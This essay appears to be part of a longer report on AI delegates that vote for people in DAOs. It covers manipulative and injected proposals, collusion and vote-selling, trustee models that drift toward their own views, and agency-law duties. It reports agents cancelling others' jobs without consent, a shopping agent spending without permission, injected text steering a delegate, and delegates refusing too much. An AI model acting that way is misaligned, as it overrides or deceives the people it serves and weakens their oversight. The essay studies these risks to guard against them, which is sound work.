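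**Checking whether rewording changes the vote.** Hall also wants tools that warn users when small changes in wording change a recommendation. A delegate could write several neutral versions of a proposal, decide how it would vote on each, and consult its principal if the votes differed. This would catch some persuasive phrasing, but it would miss a false claim about investors, because a faithful paraphrase would repeat the claim. Deleting one passage at a time would test such claims better. On the Disney proposal, deleting the added section would have restored the no vote without changing what the proposal required of the company, which would have been a good reason to distrust that section.

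Under quadratic voting, the delegate should compare how many votes it casts as well as which side it takes, or it would miss the car park's gain in votes. It should also evaluate the original text more than once, since a model can give different answers by chance. Some honestly written proposals would fail the test because the decision was close, so a changed vote should lead to a question rather than an automatic no.

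Cai and colleagues put the cost of one reading by their detector at about 1.6 cents, so testing ten versions would cost about 16 cents. But people who write proposals can afford the same test and can keep rewriting a proposal until it passes.

Suppose a delegate uses three models to read a proposal, and a certain wording fools each of them 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the wording fools at least two models about 10 per cent of the time and all three less than 1 per cent of the time. A delegate that asks its principal whenever the models disagree is therefore much safer than one that follows the majority. The advantage shrinks if the models make the same mistakes, and a proposal's author who knows which models the delegate uses can test the wording on all of them.

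**Asking a person to confirm.** Hall would treat AI as one adviser among several and no longer lets his delegate vote unsupervised. Asking a person to confirm every vote would defeat the purpose of having a delegate, and people may approve whatever they see. Few Habermolt users, for instance, revised their agents' opinions. A summary that the delegate writes for its principal may also repeat false claims from the proposal. The principal should see the passages that most affected the recommendation and a warning if the proposal contained hidden text.

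The delegate also should not be the only judge of when to ask the principal, because injected text could persuade it that it doesn't need to. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends that separate software block risky actions until they pass an independent check or the user confirms them. For a delegate, that software could hold back the ballot whenever the models disagree, deleting text changes the vote, or the proposal would move more money than the principal's limit.

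## What a delegate owes its principal and the group

Software that holds back doubtful ballots can limit the damage from a manipulative proposal, but someone still has to decide what the delegate should aim for when it does vote. The delegate could follow its principal's instructions, judge for itself what is good for its principal, observe limits for the sake of other voters, or work for the whole group. These aims usually lead to the same ballot when the principal has clear views and nobody is offering a deal, but they lead to different ballots in harder cases.

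### Following stated preferences

The simplest position treats the delegate as an extension of its principal:

1. People are entitled to use their votes as they like, even unwisely.
2. What people say they want is the best evidence of how they would vote.
3. A delegate should therefore vote as its principal has said, or as those statements suggest the principal would.

Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each piece of legislation. Each citizen would decide how much freedom their agent has and when to step in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that someone who acts through a delegate is using a right they already have. The delegate has no right of its own, so it has no obvious basis for overruling its principal.

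The second premise is more doubtful, because people may tell a delegate to do things they would not do themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites several studies in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. Someone who would be ashamed to open a fake account might be comfortable telling software to get as much money as it can.

Lavi would answer that owners can step in. A principal can at least recognise and withdraw a bad instruction, whereas a delegate's bad judgement may be harder to spot. But this works only if people check, and few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written.

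### Serving considered interests

A trustee would instead cast the ballot that is best for its principal:

1. A representative should serve people's interests, which may differ from their first opinion on a question.
2. A delegate with time to study the question can judge those interests better than a principal who has not studied it.
3. The delegate should therefore vote as its principal would after careful thought, even if the principal now says otherwise.

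The politician Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of representatives using their own judgement in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He told voters that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He argued that making laws takes reasoning, and that it makes no sense for voters to settle a question before the debate, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who will hear the arguments.

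Burke's argument only partly supports AI trustees. It gives a delegate that has read the whole discussion some reason to depart from an instruction its principal wrote beforehand. But Burke also said that members of Parliament should serve the whole nation and should not promote a local interest that was plainly against the good of everyone else. An AI trustee that serves only its principal is closer to an ambassador for a rival interest, which Burke did not want members to be.

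The premise about better judgement is the easiest to test. *From Delegates to Trustees* used 100 fictional Americans whose biographies GPT-4o had written. Four models voted for each of them on ten contested policies and on five where experts largely agree. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for the person, and the researchers combined these estimates in two ways. One gave a weight w to the short term and the rest to the long term:

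U = w × u_short + (1 − w) × u_long.

The other had the model give a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and reduced the later scores by a factor δ between 0 and 1:

U = u_0 + δ × u_1 + δ² × u_2 + … + δ⁵ × u_5.

The trustee voted yes if U was higher for yes than for no.

Suppose a carbon tax scores 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 for a commuter over the six periods, while rejecting it scores 60, 55, 50, 45, 45 and 45. If δ is 1, the trustee supports the tax by 340 to 300. If δ is 0.5, it opposes the tax by about 110 to 80. Whoever chooses δ can therefore decide the vote without learning anything new about the commuter.

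The researchers also asked each model how it would vote with no particular person in mind. The table shows how often the votes matched this default, averaged over the four models, when the trustee gave most weight to the long term. Experts largely agree on the last two policies but not on the others.

| Policy | Model as delegate | Model as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| More immigration | 59% | 92% |
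| Compulsory sex education | 68% | 93% |
| A higher minimum wage | 59% | 80% |
| Stricter regulation of abortion | 57% | 64% |
| Genetically modified food | 78% | 99% |
| Higher tariffs | 61% | 62% |

The overall change on tariffs was small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Agreement rose from 63 to 99 per cent for Claude Sonnet but fell from 64 to 3 per cent for GPT-4o mini, whose answers on tariffs depended on the wording of the question.

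Trusteeship also affected some groups much more than others. On the contested policies, the votes the model cast on behalf of Republicans matched its default 19 per cent of the time when it acted as a delegate and 62 per cent when it acted as a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. A trustee like this could vote on a Republican's behalf for many policies that person opposes.

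*From Delegates to Trustees* describes the move towards expert opinion as a possible benefit, but every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five consensus policies. The experiment therefore does not show whether the trustees reasoned well about people's interests or drifted towards the models' own opinions. The voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they endorsed the result. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

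A defender of trusteeship can reply that the delegate need not be a trustee on every question. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that being willing to delegate every decision requires near-perfect agreement on values. But people sensibly delegate particular decisions to advisers whose values differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. A DAO member could let a delegate judge whether an asset is safe collateral, but have it follow the member's stated views on whether to fund a political campaign.

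### Respecting the purpose of the voting rule

The first two positions give other voters no protection unless the principal happens to care about them. A third position adds limits:

1. A principal can ask a delegate to use the influence that the voting rule gives them, but not to take more.
2. Selling votes and inventing voters defeat the purpose of the rule, whether or not its text forbids them.
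3. A delegate should therefore pursue its principal's interests within the purpose of the rule, and refuse to sell votes or use false identities.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes an agent's rights as borrowed. If a delegate only exercises its principal's right to vote, running ten delegates should not give anyone ten votes. The text of a rule may not be enough, because when rules are clear, someone will find a way to violate their spirit for private advantage, as Schneider argues in *Constitutional agents for online governance*.

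Critics can dispute the second premise, because people disagree about a rule's purpose. Some defend vote markets because they put passive tokens to use, and a vote trade can leave every district better off. A delegate that refuses such deals may be enforcing its developer's opinion against its principal's interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects to such interference and argues that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal unless that would break the law.

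The best reply is to keep the list of forbidden acts short, have the group adopt it, and show it to principals before they appoint a delegate. A delegate does not betray its principals by keeping to terms they accepted. Someone who thinks the group's list is wrong would still object, but they could try to change it openly.

Strategic misreports are harder to judge, since they use only the principal's own vote. In the vote on the vacant lot, Dina's delegate ranked the playground last although she preferred it to the car park. Many people see nothing wrong with voting tactically, but a ballot is also a statement in the principal's name, and Dina might not want her neighbours to think she hates playgrounds. A sensible default is for the delegate to vote sincerely, and to misreport only if the principal asks for it and the group has not ruled it out.

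### One agent for the whole group

The last position does away with separate delegates:

1. Members of a group have a common interest in decisions that work well for everyone.
2. An agent that knows what everyone needs can find better compromises than agents that each serve one person.
3. The group should therefore have one shared agent that acts for all its members.

Schneider suggests that an online community could write a plain-language constitution for such an agent. The constitution could include the community's values as well as fixed procedures, such as the majority needed to amend it, and members could overrule the agent by a supermajority vote. He came to this idea reluctantly because he had long thought that predictable software should control who holds power.

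The best evidence for the second premise comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which compared a coordinator that served every user with teams of agents that each served one user. Across 77 scenarios, the users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Teams whose agents could message one another did worse overall than the coordinator in all four settings.

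The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible. The third shows how often the agents booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

| Setting | Separate agents | Coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
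| Merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Booking urgent patients | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, the agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the team's order had almost always been sent the request, but often had not read it before ordering. The researchers reran failed attempts with Opus 5. The team honoured the request 45.5 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

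Agents also failed by doing nothing or by interfering with others. When the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent. The remedies varied by setting and included a lead agent, a stated order of priorities and clearer instructions about booking.

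These results apply less to voting itself than to what happens before and after a vote, when delegates negotiate a proposal or divide the work of carrying it out. Nobody voted in the experiments, and a vote already supplies some of what the teams lacked, including a common deadline and a fixed way to combine everyone's choices. In a vote, one delegate also can't delete another's ballot.

The users' requests also competed in ways that left room for compromise, and the researchers could score the results against a known best outcome. In a vote on whether to build a stadium, people disagree about which outcome is best. Even a coordinator designed to be fair would have to decide how to weigh the noise one person would suffer against the enjoyment another would get. If it gave more weight to people who seemed to care more, principals would have a reason to exaggerate, as Alice and Bob did when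 the decision was the average of their positions.

Conflicting interests are therefore the main problem for the first premise. Schneider's override vote partly solves this, but if it takes two-thirds of members to overrule the agent, a dissatisfied 60 per cent cannot do so. Anyone trying to manipulate the decision would also have only one agent to fool. A shared agent seems more useful as a mediator that drafts proposals for people or their own delegates to vote on.

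### Three difficult cases

The example of Mira and Jonas, the founders who could profit by supporting each other's projects, shows how the positions differ in practice. Suppose Mira tells her delegate to use any legal tactic to win money in a quadratic funding round. Jonas's delegate then proposes that both delegates split their donations between the two projects. Mira's delegate must also vote on a change to the DAO's accounting rules, about which she has no opinion.

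| Position | "Use any legal tactic" | The swap with Jonas | No opinion on the accounting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Obey | Accept | Abstain |
| Considered interests | Obey unless it would harm Mira later | Probably accept | Vote for what seems best for her |
| Purpose of the rule | Find real supporters but refuse to invent them | Refuse unless the support is sincere | Ask, or abstain if her interests are unclear |
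| One shared agent | Treat her order as one request among many | Refuse | Decide for the group |

**Any legal tactic.** With a full match, Mira's delegate could turn $100 into $10,000 by giving $1 to each of 100 real people on condition that they donate it to her project. This might be legal if the round's terms do not mention it, and every donor would pass an identity check. But the donations would show only that 100 people were willing to pass on a dollar, not that they supported the project.

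A delegate that respects the purpose of the rule could ask whether each donation reflects a choice by the person whose name is on it. Under that test, it could ask 100 users of Mira's software to give $1 each of their own money. It should tell Mira which tactics it has refused, so that she does not assume it has done everything she asked.

With a full match, swapping $50 each earns Mira and Jonas $100 apiece and costs the pool $200. Mira benefits from other projects in the pool too, but if the loss falls equally on 1,000 people, her share is 20 cents. Unless she cares about the other 999 or fears for her reputation, her considered interests favour the swap, and a trustee acting on them would make it.

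If we go by the purpose of the rule instead, the answer depends on whether Mira would have supported Jonas's project anyway. Her delegate could settle this by recording, before it talks to other delegates, how it plans to divide her money. It can go ahead if the plan already gave Jonas $50, but it should refuse if the $50 appeared only after he promised something in return.

**When Mira has no opinion**, abstaining respects what she has said and, under quadratic voting, leaves her more credits for issues she cares about. If the delegate votes anyway, it may use its model's default, and many such guesses can outweigh the votes of people with strong views, as in the stadium example.

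But a principal can have a stake in the result without having said anything about it. Suppose the proposal would send the DAO's whole treasury to the proposal's author. Mira may never have mentioned this possibility, but her delegate can safely infer that she would oppose it. The delegate should vote no, because attackers rely on absent voters. A delegate can act on an inference that almost any principal in the same position would endorse, and should ask or abstain when reasonable people would disagree.

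### When only one delegate refuses to collude

Limits that protect the group can be costly for the principals whose delegates observe them. The earlier example of ten voters, each with their own project, shows how much. Suppose Mira is one of them. If a contract makes the colluders split their credits evenly among their projects, hers gets these shares of the money:

| Other founders willing to collude | If Mira refuses | If Mira joins |
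|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 3.6% | 10% |

In every row, Mira does better by joining, even though nobody gains once all ten have joined. If the other nine collude and her delegate refuses on principle, she loses almost two-thirds of her money and the refusal doesn't protect the vote.

A developer can train its model to refuse deals, which works best when a deal needs everyone's consent. For this reason, Zeng and Rudzicz argue that safety depends on the mix of models as well as on each model's refusal rate. If half of all delegates refused, both delegates in a random pair would accept only a quarter of the time. But the willing delegates could look for one another, and principals who lost money could switch to the willing delegates.

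Refusing too much is also a failure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests agents that represent one person while dealing with others. An agent that refuses everything never reveals a secret, but it fails when its principal asks for a summary of her own notes. Similarly, a delegate that rejected every coalition would never collude, but it would miss deals that benefit everyone.

**Shared standards.** If the main developers adopted the same limits on what their agents will do, principals could not gain by switching between their models, and no developer would lose customers by being strict. Standards suit acts that are easy to define, such as selling a vote, voting under several identities or giving a buyer control of the voting key. They are less suited to deciding which coalitions are fair, since a few companies would then set political rules for everyone. People could also avoid the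 standards by running an open model themselves.

If a voting rule makes collusion less profitable, people lose less when their delegates refuse to collude, whichever models the delegates use. Such a rule also protects people who vote without AI. But rules such as pairwise-bounded funding can also penalise people who sincerely agree.

The voting rule is the best place to start because, unlike shared standards or refusal by individual delegates, it does not depend on which software people choose. Shared standards can then cover vote sales and false identities that organisers cannot detect. Refusal by individual delegates is still useful, but principals should know what they may lose by it. A delegate that turns down an offer could also report it to the organisers, which might help the group even when refusal alone would not.

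### What agency law requires

In common-law countries such as the United States, agency law governs people who agree to act for someone else under that person's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes the main duties. A human agent must stay within the authority they have been given, put the principal's interests ahead of their own, take reasonable care and pass on relevant information.

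An agent's authority includes doing what it reasonably believes its principal wants. In one example, a person tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although other services cost $75 and $100. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because the person stressed urgency and did not mention cost. A delegate told to support parks could vote for a new park, but voting for a tax to fund one might exceed its authority if the principal also dislikes taxes.

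The duty of loyalty also rules out conflicts of interest. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), agents must not profit from a transaction they carry out for the principal, support the other side in it, or use the principal's confidential information for someone else. A human agent who advised Mira on her donations while secretly taking money from Jonas would break this duty.

These duties do not automatically bind an AI delegate. Desai and Riedl argue that software is not an agent in the legal sense, because it cannot consent to the relationship and does not fear penalties as a person would. They want engineers to design software to meet the duties, and companies to remain responsible for their products. A Canadian civil tribunal took a similar view of responsibility after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. It rejected the airline's argument that it was not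 liable for what the chatbot said.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks the records of AI negotiators against five duties. For instance, an agent fails if it accepts terms worse than its principal's limit, reveals that limit or takes a binding step without authority. Reaching an agreement does not count as success when no acceptable agreement exists. A similar test for voting could check whether a delegate exceeded its budget, revealed its principal's priorities to a rival or voted on a subject it was supposed to refer back to its principal.

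Loyalty is difficult to guarantee when a company runs the delegate. Desai and Riedl point out that under OpenAI's February 2025 specification, models were supposed to put the platform's and developer's instructions before the user's. They conclude that an agent that follows this order could count in law as working for the company. If a fund manager ran its investors' delegates this way, the manager's hidden instructions could override the investors'.

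The law on votes cast by AI is less settled than general agency law. Fulay and colleagues describe the legal framework for fiduciary responsibility in AI proxy voting as uncertain. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that this approach relies on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law. A DAO with members in many countries therefore cannot assume the same duties protect all of them.

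### Consent, records and accountability

Under all four positions, people need ways to authorise an agent, check it and stop it. Each principal needs these powers under the first three, and the group needs them too when the agent is shared.

A principal should consent to what a delegate may do as well as to using one. Desai and Riedl distinguish between asking what an instruction means at the start and asking for confirmation before acting. A voting delegate could ask at the start which subjects it may decide and whether it may make deals, then ask for confirmation only on ballots that are unusually important or outside those limits. A promise to ask is not enough. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to seek permission before significant actions, but a journalist reported that it had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking.

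Fulay and colleagues propose notifying investors of each vote and the reasons for it, and letting them correct the AI's understanding of their views. The delegate should identify which of the principal's statements it relied on and where it guessed, because a plausible explanation alone could persuade people to accept a ballot that does not represent them. Where votes are for sale, records should be private and unsigned, since a signed record can prove to a buyer how the delegate voted.

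Principals must be able to dismiss the delegate at any time. In agency law, the principal's right of control includes the power to revoke the agent's authority. The principal of an AI delegate must therefore be able to replace the voting key without the delegate's cooperation and cancel any standing permission to make deals. An expiry date would help people who forget they have a delegate, but it would also shut down agents protecting an abandoned DAO. The delegate's authority to vote against emptying the treasury could therefore renew automatically, while its other powers would expire unless the principal confirmed them.

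Mistaken votes are harder to undo than mistaken purchases. Desai and Riedl expect spending limits, declined cards and refunds to contain many errors in online shopping, but a ballot can't be changed once the vote is final. Groups could let principals change their delegates' ballots until voting closes. They could also add a short correction period afterward, although this would give vote buyers more time.

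According to Desai and Riedl, agency law does not require anyone to disclose that they are using an AI agent. They favour disclosure anyway, because it lets others decide how to deal with the software. In a secret ballot, organisers could publish how many votes came from AI delegates and which models cast them, without identifying any principal. Voters would then know if one model had cast most of the ballots. Organisers should not use the information to discount individual ballots, because that would give people a reason to hide their delegates.

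Liability is the least developed of these protections. One principal could rarely prove a loss from a wrong ballot, because one vote seldom changes the result. A fault in one company's software that changed 10,000 ballots could decide the vote, but each principal might still have too little at stake to sue. In its contract with the company, a group could require prompt notice of faults, an independent check of the affected ballots, and payment for a new vote if the fault could have changed the result.
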